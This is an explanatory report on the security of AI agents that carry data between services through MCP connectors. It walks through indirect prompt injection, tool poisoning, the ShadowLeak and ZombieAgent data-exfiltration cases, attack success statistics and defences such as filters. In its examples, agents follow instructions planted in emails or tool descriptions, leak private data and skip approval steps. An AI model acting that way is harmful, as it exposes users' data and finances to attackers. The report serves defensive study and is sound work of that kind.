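# Security and maintenance risks of using AI agents to exchange data between services

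## How an agent carries data between two services

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out by operating other software. Companies have begun to use agents to move data between services that nobody designed to work together. For example, an agent can open the invoices in a company's mailbox, identify the total and the tax on each, and enter them in the accounting service. A few years ago that job needed a clerk, or a programmer who knew both systems. The agent does it cheaply, but it reads text that strangers wrote, it needs access to both services, and someone has to repair the link when either service changes.

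### Interfaces, schemas and permissions

Programs exchange data with a service through its application programming interface (API), a set of addresses that accept requests, with fixed rules for what a request must contain and what comes back. An accounting service might have one address for looking up a supplier and another for creating a bill. The big platforms adopted a style of API called REST because it is simple, according to *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026). With REST, a program uses the web's ordinary commands, and the data usually travels as JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values.

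A data schema defines a record's fields, the type of value each field takes and how the fields nest. Two services can hold the same facts in different schemas. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a weather service that moves to a new version. The old version gives a city, a temperature in Celsius, a wind speed in kilometres per hour and a written date. The new one puts the city's name inside a location field, uses Fahrenheit and miles per hour, and gives the time in seconds since 1970. A temperature of 18.5 in Amsterdam must therefore become 65.3. If a program copied 18.5 across unchanged, the record would still be valid but would wrongly report a temperature below freezing.

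The service also has to know who is behind a request. Services commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act in another service without giving that program a password. According to Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, the user usually signs in and consents, and the program then receives an access token that represents both the user and the program. The program sends this token with each API call. The token's scopes define which actions and data it permits. For example, one token may let a program read mail, while another also lets it send mail.

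This technology is well established, but connecting two services by hand is still expensive. Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* that engineers have to build the connecting software separately for each pair of systems. Someone on at least one side must read the other side's documentation, learn what its fields mean, and then write, test and install a converter. Ten services make forty-five pairs, which need ninety converters if data is to flow in both directions. Each new version of an API can also require updated code and another round of compatibility tests. Marro and Torr conclude that many useful integrations are never built because the expected benefit is smaller than the cost of building and maintaining them.

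### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them. A connector packages a set of these tools to give an agent access to one service. *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, by the campaign group Privacy International, gives the example of a calendar connector with separate tools for retrieving, creating and editing events. The user first decides whether to connect the calendar, then which tools the chatbot may use.

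The dominant open standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and it contains a client that communicates with the server. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the steps in a tool call. First, the host fetches the server's list of tools, each with a name, a schema for its inputs and usually a description in ordinary language. The model receives this list with the user's request, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call, and the result goes back to the model, which decides what to do next.

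With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer can build one server that every compatible AI application can use, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores*. Most of these connectors are thin layers over existing interfaces. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 116 official servers, which found that 89% relied wholly or partly on an existing REST API. About 92% of the tools only passed a call on to that API, and they exposed a median of 19% of the available operations. The services keep their own interfaces and schemas, so something still has to translate between them, for example when a mailbox and an accounting service write dates differently.

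### Three ways of working

An agent adapter is a language-model agent that moves data between two services and translates between their formats or interfaces. It can do this in three ways, which differ in how much of the data passes through the model.

In direct conversion, the model itself rewrites each record into the target format. Falcão and colleagues illustrate the method with a record of a person. The sending system supplies an address and a single name field, "Alice J. Smith", but the receiving service requires separate first and family names. Software puts the record into a prompt with a sample of the desired format, and the model should return "Alice" and "Smith". It should leave out the middle initial and the address because the target format has no fields for them. The method is attractive because nobody has to write a rule for splitting names. But the model reads every live record,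 and the same record may come out differently on a second run. Larsen and Moghaddam class the method as non-deterministic. They set the randomness of the model's output to zero where they could, but several of the models they tested do not accept that setting.

With a generated adapter, the model is given sample data and the target format and writes the conversion code once. *Autonomous Interoperability*, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains that the adapter then handles incoming data without the model. Ordinary conversion code of this kind gives the same output for the same input, although a model that receives the same request twice may write two different programs. A stored converter in Larsen and Moghaddam's system runs in under a millisecond, while converting data with the language model itself took between 9 and 104 seconds on average, depending on the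 model. The generated adapters in their tests were also somewhat more accurate on average. However, the code is less flexible, and a change in the incoming format can mean generating it again.

The remaining way is to operate a web page as a person would, which an agent can do even where a service offers no API. The model reads the page's underlying structure or its visible elements, decides what to click or type, checks the result and continues. The Paypers' *Payhawk launches AI invoice retrieval agents with Cloudflare* (2026) describes an agent from Payhawk, a Bulgarian company with an expenses platform. After an employee logs it in through a secure browser session, the agent searches suppliers' web portals and downloads the invoices, then fills in the required fields and submits them. The feature began as a preview for selected customers. An agent working this way reads live pages throughout,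 including any content unrelated to its task, and two runs of the same task may take different paths or produce different results. Reliability has still risen quickly. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, Marro and Torr report that the success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people.

### Universal interoperability

In an article at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Marro and Torr write that these methods lead to "universal interoperability", the capability of any two digital services to exchange data, use each other's functions and coordinate work "seamlessly via AI-mediated adapters". The term covers services with APIs and those that have only pages for human visitors. The adapter identifies the available operations, infers which fields correspond, and produces the necessary code or clicks while it runs.

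Older methods require people to work out in advance what the data and interfaces mean. Fixed middleware, software that converts messages between two systems, follows rules that an engineer wrote for systems known in advance. Scripted screen automation clicks through a web page in a set sequence, and it fails when the layout changes because the script has no information about what each button does. Shared ontologies are formal vocabularies that let all parties describe their data in the same terms. They could in principle remove the need for translation, but experts must build them and organisations must adopt them, and Fraunhofer IESE judges that such technologies never took off.

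In practice, the line between conventional and AI-driven integration is less sharp than the definition suggests. A generated adapter is AI-driven only while the model is writing it, and after that it runs as fixed middleware. An agent that works through connectors also depends on tools that someone programmed beforehand, even if nobody programmed the particular combination. "Any two services" describes a goal that Marro and Torr want the field to embrace and that others regard with more caution.

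### One invoice, step by step

A company whose suppliers email their invoices might give an agent two connectors, one for the mailbox and one for the accounting service. Meridian (2026), an accounting platform, announced a free connector for the QuickBooks accounting service in August that lets an agent enter a batch of invoices or create bills. The user chooses read-only or read-write access for each company. IBTimes UK's *Xero Connects Live Accounts Data To Google Gemini* (2026) reports that Xero's link to Google's assistant requires explicit confirmation from a person before any action that changes financial data.

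Suppose a paper merchant emails a PDF invoice. It lists an invoice number, the date 03/04/2026, a total of "1.250,00 EUR" and bank account details. The accounting service requires the supplier's identification number, the date in year-month-day order, a currency code and the amount as a plain decimal number.

1. An employee signs in to both services and consents to the agent's access. Each service issues a token. The company now has two credentials in a place where it had none, so credential leakage becomes possible, and the scopes of the tokens set the limits of any later misuse of permissions.
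2. The host fetches the two lists of tools and passes them to the model. Outside text enters here for the first time, since the connectors' makers wrote the descriptions. They can also alter them after the company has approved the connector, which is connector drift.
3. The agent calls a mail tool to look for new invoices, and the connector uses the mailbox token. Back come the body of the email and the text of the PDF. The supplier wrote both, or someone posing as the supplier did. This is the point at which prompt injection arises.
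4. The model matches the fields and converts the values. "1.250,00" has to become 1250.00, though a reader used to English notation might take it for one and a quarter. The date could be 3 April or 4 March. A wrong choice here may become a silent data error.
5. The agent calls the tool that creates a bill, and the connector uses the accounting token. Now something is written to the company's books. The accounting service receives a valid request under a valid authorisation, whoever's wishes lie behind it, and the agent may have become a confused deputy.
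6. The accounting service returns the number of the new bill, and the agent goes on to the next email. Some months later the merchant redesigns its invoices, or the accounting service renames a field. This is schema drift, and the work of coping with it is part of the technical debt that the link has created.

This company uses direct conversion in the fourth step, which suits a mailbox full of invoices in different layouts. Fraunhofer IESE recommends generated adapters for large volumes of data in a stable structure. If the paper merchant sent a thousand invoices a month as files in one fixed format, the model could write a converter once and would not need to read later invoices. The third step would then carry quite different security risks. If a supplier published its invoices only behind a login, the company would have reason to use an agent that operates the web page, as Payhawk's does.

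### How many connectors there are

There is no complete count of connectors and MCP servers, and the available counts measure different things. The AI companies keep directories of connectors for their own users. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* followed two of these directories in May and June 2026. PromptArmor is a security firm that sells connector monitoring, so it has an interest in making the subject look urgent. Anyone can publish an MCP server outside these directories. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted the servers in the public MCP registry twice, 39 days apart. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, searched directories, software package registries and public code for candidate servers. Tang and colleagues merged listings from 17 marketplaces and removed duplicates.

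| What was counted | Period | Connectors or servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connectors (PromptArmor) | Early May to end of June 2026 | 1,014 to 1,933 | 7,148 to 20,214 |
| Claude connectors (PromptArmor) | Early May to end of June 2026 | 428 to 535 | 5,905 to 7,750 |
| Public MCP registry (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*) | 14 July to 22 August 2026 | 16,548 to 24,135 | No count |
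| Candidate server projects (Tounoussi and colleagues) | June 2026 | 78,302 | 284,845 |
| Servers across 17 marketplaces (Tang and colleagues) | Published October 2026 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

The tool counts in the last two rows differ almost fivefold, probably in large part because the studies used different methods. Tang and colleagues extracted tool definitions from source code. Tounoussi and colleagues used one directory's lists and contacted servers directly, which worked only for servers they could reach or start without credentials or local setup. They also warn that their candidates include false positives. Growth since the summer is easier to establish than the total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the Claude directory had over 950 servers in late July, used by millions of people every day. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents*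 (2026) reports that OpenAI's new background agents can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

Many published servers do the same job. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that send an email through Gmail, some published by organisations and some by individuals, and last updated between 15 and 480 days earlier. Figures for actual use are scarcer. A project that uses MCP servers typically names them in a configuration file, and Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 such declarations in public code, but this count does not cover use inside private companies. The release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits, but downloads do not measure how many working connections exist.

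The relevant tools for the invoice agent are those that can change something. At the end of June, PromptArmor counted at least one tool that can write in 46% of ChatGPT's connectors and 55% of Claude's. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools, found that tools which act on their surroundings rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether anyone ran the tools. Software work accounted for 90% of those downloads, so the invoice agent belonged to a small minority at that time.

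## Prompt injection through exchanged data

The invoice agent reads emails from people outside the company. If an email contains an instruction to forward other messages to a stranger, the agent may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the data it reads as an instruction. Researchers usually call it indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which someone types the hostile text into the chat. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who drew on a large public competition in attacking agents, name emails, documents and code repositories as sources that expose an agent to it.

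### One sequence of tokens

Before each step, the host joins the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the employee's request and the email into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text encoded as numbers, and the model continues that sequence. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies this as the root of prompt injection, because models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Markers show where the email begins and ends, and developers train their models to put the user's words ahead of text that a tool returned. But the model learns this priority from examples, as a tendency, and unfamiliar wording can defeat it. The outcome also varies between runs, so a malicious email that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

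Training a model to ignore every request it finds in data would not work. A genuine invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number with the payment, and the agent should copy that number into the right field. Whether a sentence is information or a command depends on the agent's task, so the model has to judge each case.

A company's exposure to prompt injection depends on how its agent adapter works. With direct conversion, the model reads every incoming invoice, so an attacker could put hostile text in any of them. On a web page, the hostile text could also be in an advertisement or a comment. A generated adapter copies the text of an invoice as a string of characters, but hostile text in the sample data could still reach the model when it writes the adapter's code.

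### Jailbreaks, SQL injection and false invoices

In prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party, and the user is normally the victim. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its developer's rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. The action that injected text calls for may be ordinary, such as forwarding an email, which is harmless when the owner of the mailbox asks for it. A model that refuses only dangerous requests will therefore not refuse an injected request to forward an email.

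Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Some web programs build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, the database may run it. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and the values separately. The database settles the command's structure before it fills in the blanks, so no value can add to the command. SQL injection persists only because some programs lack this protection. Language models have no equivalent protection, since instructions and data arrive by the same route. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

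False data is a separate problem from prompt injection. Suppose a fraudster poses as the paper merchant and emails an invoice in the usual layout, with a new bank account number. The agent copies the number into the bill, as the company asked, and the company pays the fraudster. This is fraud rather than injection because the invoice didn't change the agent's task, so even a perfect defence against injection would let it through. The same trick worked on human clerks. The company can stop it by checking the facts, for example by comparing the account number with the one on file or telephoning the merchant on a known number.

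Suppose the email also tells any software reading it to replace the merchant's stored bank details and skip the approval step. If the agent complies, that is prompt injection. An email that says "We have changed banks, please update your records" is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the company authorised the agent to do, not on the email's wording. If the company told the agent only to enter bills, and the agent edits the merchant's record because of the email, it has taken an instruction from the data, even if the merchant is honest and really has changed banks. If the company told the agent to keep merchant records current from incoming mail, the edit is part of the job, and false details would again be fraud.

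According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Attackers have reason to make injected instructions look like ordinary messages, because a filter that looks for crude commands to disregard earlier instructions will miss an attack written as a polite business email.

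### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction can do only what the agent's tools allow. Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data, and calls the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

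An agent that connects two services can have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, even if each service lacks one of the three. For example, an agent with a mailbox connector that can read mail but not send it has private data and untrusted content, but no obvious way to send anything out. If the company then connects its accounting service, which can email invoices and statements to customers, an attacker can send an email that instructs the agent to put private information into an outgoing statement. The accounting service might have been fairly safe on its own, because only employees typed into it. This combination is hard to avoid because such links exist to move information between services, often from one that outsiders can write to.

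A single connector can be enough for an attack. Willison describes one on the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Data can also leak in less obvious ways, because any tool that requests a web address, loads an image, or shows the user a link to click can pass information in the address.

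The three conditions apply to theft. To put a false bill in a company's accounts, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can write to the accounts. The agent then enters the bill using permissions the company granted.

### Leaks through a search query

A tool that only searches can leak data without changing anything in any service, because its queries go to whoever runs the search service. If the invoice agent looks up a supplier in an outside company register, the register's operator receives the supplier's name. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add the company's bank balance to the query, the operator receives that too.

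The security blog Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* tests this on ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the agent works alone for many minutes. At the time, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it offered exactly two tools, search and fetch, which kept out tools that alter or delete data. The blogger built a connector that met this rule and recorded every query, then connected it alongside Linear, a service where software teams track their work. Some Linear tickets contained planted instructions. ChatGPT sent sensitive information from the tickets to the test connector, and in one query it combined the name of a live system with login details collected from several tickets.

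An injection also happened accidentally when an old ticket still held hostile text from a test of another company's agent. ChatGPT began looking for a tool to post a message on Slack, as the text instructed. Data can also leak without hostile text. Embrace The Red points out that an agent may use what it finds in one source to query another in the normal course of research. A web search would send that data to the search company, where an attacker would not necessarily see it, but a connector run by the attacker would send it directly to them.

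### Instructions in a tool's description

Outside text also enters through the tool descriptions that connectors' makers write. In tool poisoning, someone puts malicious instructions into these descriptions. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the model processes them as natural-language instructions. The model uses a description to decide when and how to call the tool, so a useful description has to influence the model, and an attacker exploits that influence. Suppose the company adds a free connector for exchange rates. Its description is in the same sequence of tokens as the invoices and the mail tools, and it can affect what the agent does with them even if the agent never looks up a rate.

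Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven MCP clients they tested passed on tool descriptions without checking the text. The protocol does not require clients to check it. Some clients asked the user to approve each call, but a long value ran off the side of the window, so a user could approve the call without seeing the stolen data at the end of the value. An earlier analysis they cite found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers.

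*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of the attack on servers for five services, including GitHub and PayPal. A description on the attacker's server told the agent to finish the user's task and then make one more call, which sent the user's request and the results to the attacker. Across 18 combinations of model and server, the agent made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of runs. In 16 of the combinations, the agent's task completion rate changed by at most 6.63 percentage points, so a user who judged the agent by its results would have little reason to suspect an attack.

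These rates probably overstate the danger for the newest models, because the four models Hu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, date from 2024 and 2025. The attack also works only if the user has enabled the malicious server and the host allows the extra call without separate approval. The first condition is not hard to meet, because anyone can publish a server and many servers do the same job.

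### Two attacks on ChatGPT's connectors

Two cases from 2025 show a complete attack and what happened to the fix. Researchers at Radware, which sells security products, including protection for agents, discovered both and reported them to OpenAI. Both were demonstrations with no real victims.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode when it has access to Gmail and the web. The attacker sent an email that looked like routine office business but contained instructions that the agent could read and the formatting hid from a human reader. When the user later asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read this message along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It then requested a URL controlled by the attacker that contained an employee's name and home address. The user did not click on anything and saw no sign of the leak. The company's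 network security software could not detect the request because it came from OpenAI's servers.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT could now open a web address only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added. This blocked the method the researchers had used to send data out, but the model could still follow instructions in an email.

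In September the researchers found a way around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the rule governed how ChatGPT composed an address but let it choose among complete addresses supplied in an email. That choice could convey information. The attack's entry point and the resulting data loss were much as before, with private data leaving the mailbox after the user asked for an ordinary task.

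The researchers later used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations. The leak then resumed in every new chat. OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors separate, but the barrier worked in only one direction. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. In another variant, the agent collected addresses from the inbox and the attacker's server emailed the same message to each of them, so the attack could spread through an organisation.

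OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. According to the news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. This restriction is broader than the previous one because it depends on where the link came from rather than on whether ChatGPT changed it. It still works by blocking a route through which data could leave. Willison had noted in June 2025 that vendors usually fix such flaws this way, and that the method doesn't protect people who combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls every such route.

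### How often attacks succeed

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and in 2024 the AgentDojo benchmark provided a standard way to measure it. AgentDojo pairs ordinary user tasks with an attacker's goals and records which of them the agent carries out. Tests built on known attacks have since become much less useful for evaluating the leading models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, so the company trained a model to invent new attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and fail against a new one.

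AI developers differ widely in how much they report about prompt injection tests. In VentureBeat's comparison of documents available in spring 2026, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use, some of them with the number of attempts. OpenAI had given a single score for connectors under known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI still reports single scores, giving GPT-6 Sol a robustness of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The gap between the two scores matters for the invoice agent because it encounters hostile text indirectly, in other people's data.

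The best comparison across developers comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions and tests models. In its July results, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate on the tracker, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, had the highest, at 94.3%. A company that chooses such a model to save money or keep its invoices on its own computers could be taking on a much larger risk of injection.

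Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also tests models privately for AI developers. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model nevertheless came last on injection. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped build one of the benchmarks Anthropic uses, and staff from the institute and its American counterpart co-wrote the competition study by Dziemian and colleagues.

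The system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 has the most detailed figures. In its tests, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan had improved its attacks by practising on the same scenarios against earlier models. The browser test used attacks that had worked against an older Claude model. The Fable results in the table below are for the model without Anthropic's added safeguards against injection.

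| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Cases with at least one success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, public tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, public tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browser | 10 | 10 of 110 (9%) | Anthropic |
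| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer | 200 | 2 of 14 (14%) | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, programming | 200 | 31 of 40 (78%) | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, programming, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 (95%) | Anthropic |

The attack success rate clearly depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In the programming test, the original attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model. Anthropic considers this a stress test and not a forecast, because real attackers do not know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. That argument is reasonable for a stranger who emails one company, but weaker for popular products, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private.

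One product may also contain several models. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests touching on cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The newer model may be much more robust than the table suggests, but customers get the older model too. Added safeguards lowered most of the rates and reduced successes in the browser test to zero.

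None of these tests reproduces the invoice agent's work. The closest is perhaps PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and tests whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate a system. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which did almost as well as Argon in Gray Swan's tracker. The firm has a commercial interest, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model with a low attack success rate on one benchmark is still vulnerable.

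### Small rates and repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance over a hundred attempts is still about 10%. Here *n* counts only attacks, so it does not include the honest invoices a company receives, even if there are a thousand a month.

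Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's predictions differ from published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives rates after 1 and 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The table compares these rates and the Gray Swan results from July with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

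| Model | Rate at one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

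The measured rate is lower every time, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If half of all set-ups were immune and 2% of attempts succeeded against the other half, the average rate for one attempt would still be 1%. But the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen set-up would be only 43%, because repetition doesn't help against the immune half. For a company with a vulnerable set-up, the chance would be 87%, and the company may not know which half it belongs to.

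Attackers can raise their success rate by learning from failed attempts. Radware's first attempts at ShadowLeak failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious and blocked it. The researchers studied each failure and changed the message, and the final version worked every time they tried it. An average success rate across all those attempts would have been too high for the first versions and too low for the final one.

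The outcomes of attempts on different companies are also correlated. If a thousand firms use the same model with the same mailbox connector, a message that works on one will probably work on many. If attempts succeeded independently 1% of the time, an attacker who wrote to all thousand firms could expect about ten successes. With correlated outcomes, the same mailing might produce none, or several hundred on the same day.

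## Defences that keep data from acting as instructions

A company can protect an agent that reads emails from strangers in two ways. It can make the model less likely to obey an instruction hidden in an emailed invoice, by choosing a better-trained model, marking the untrusted text or filtering it first. Or it can design the system so that a model that does obey can do little harm, which researchers call a system-level defence. The first approach lowers the attacker's odds on each attempt, but the attacker can keep trying. Repeated attempts should not help against a system-level defence, because success no longer depends on fooling a model.

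### Training, marking and filtering

Training methods such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to carry on with the user's task by showing it many examples of data that contains instructions. Marking methods change the prompt rather than the model. In spotlighting, the host software marks or encodes untrusted text to give the model a clearer signal of where it came from. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data. Filters, usually smaller models trained on harmless text and known attacks, check each email before the agent reads it and either block it or remove the suspicious part.

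A company can add a filter without changing the agent, and filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. But all these methods rely on a model's judgement of a text, and a filter can misjudge an email just as the agent can. Vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker needs to get only one message through.

### Attackers who adapt

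Developers mostly tested these defences on fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and the rest to stop jailbreaking. The attackers included automated search programs, models trained to attack, and more than 500 people in an online competition. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but rose above 90% for most of them against adaptive attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

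Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources and, in the tests of filters, let them see the filter's confidence scores. A stranger who emails one company has neither advantage. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AutoDojo* to test a more ordinary attacker, who can rent a leading model, gets six rounds to improve each attack, and learns only how often the attack worked. The table's results for spotlighting and MetaSecAlign come from Nasr and colleagues, and those for the three filters come from Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

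| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |

How well PIGuard works depends on the attacker's resources and the choice of model. It blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of attacks from the low-resource adaptive attacker and 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the low-resource attacker got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

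Filters can also remove harmless text that an agent needs. With PIGuard and ProtectAI, this reduced the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested. For the invoice agent, that could mean failing to enter many genuine bills.

Leading models have improved since these tests. According to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, fixed attacks stopped working on new models in mid-2025, and by autumn 2026 attacks by people had almost stopped working too. Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describes using teams of AI agents to search for new attacks in 100 invented scenarios. The agents could reliably make even these robust models follow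 instructions in a tool's output, and every model was less robust against more capable attacking agents.

A real attack on a finished product would be harder than the attack in that experiment. The attacker's goal was a random, harmless tool call, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful actions gave it no protection. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside its Gemini models. The experiment therefore tests whether training alone has taught a model to separate data from instructions, and the result shows that it has not.

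The wording of the user's request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to the data. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the action itself open. With no defence, 87.5% of fixed attacks on such requests succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action but leaves the amount and the payee to the file. The invoice agent is in roughly this position. An employee who writes "deal with whatever is in the inbox" is making the most exposed kind of request, so a company can lower its risk at no cost by writing narrower ones.

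### How scoring changes a result

One run of one defence on a fixed set of attacks can produce very different headline numbers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) developed CASCADE, a layered filter for MCP systems, and then audited their own evaluation record by record. CASCADE combines written rules, comparison with known examples and, optionally, review by a small language model. It allows a text, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* reports a run on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were attacks.

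Most published results have only two categories, so someone must decide whether a referral counts as catching an attack. The table shows the results both ways.

| CASCADE version | Measure | Referrals count as catches | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without model review | Attacks caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Without model review | Honest texts flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| With model review | Attacks caught | 94.77% | 42.28% |
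| With model review | Honest texts flagged | 11.70% | 4.73% |

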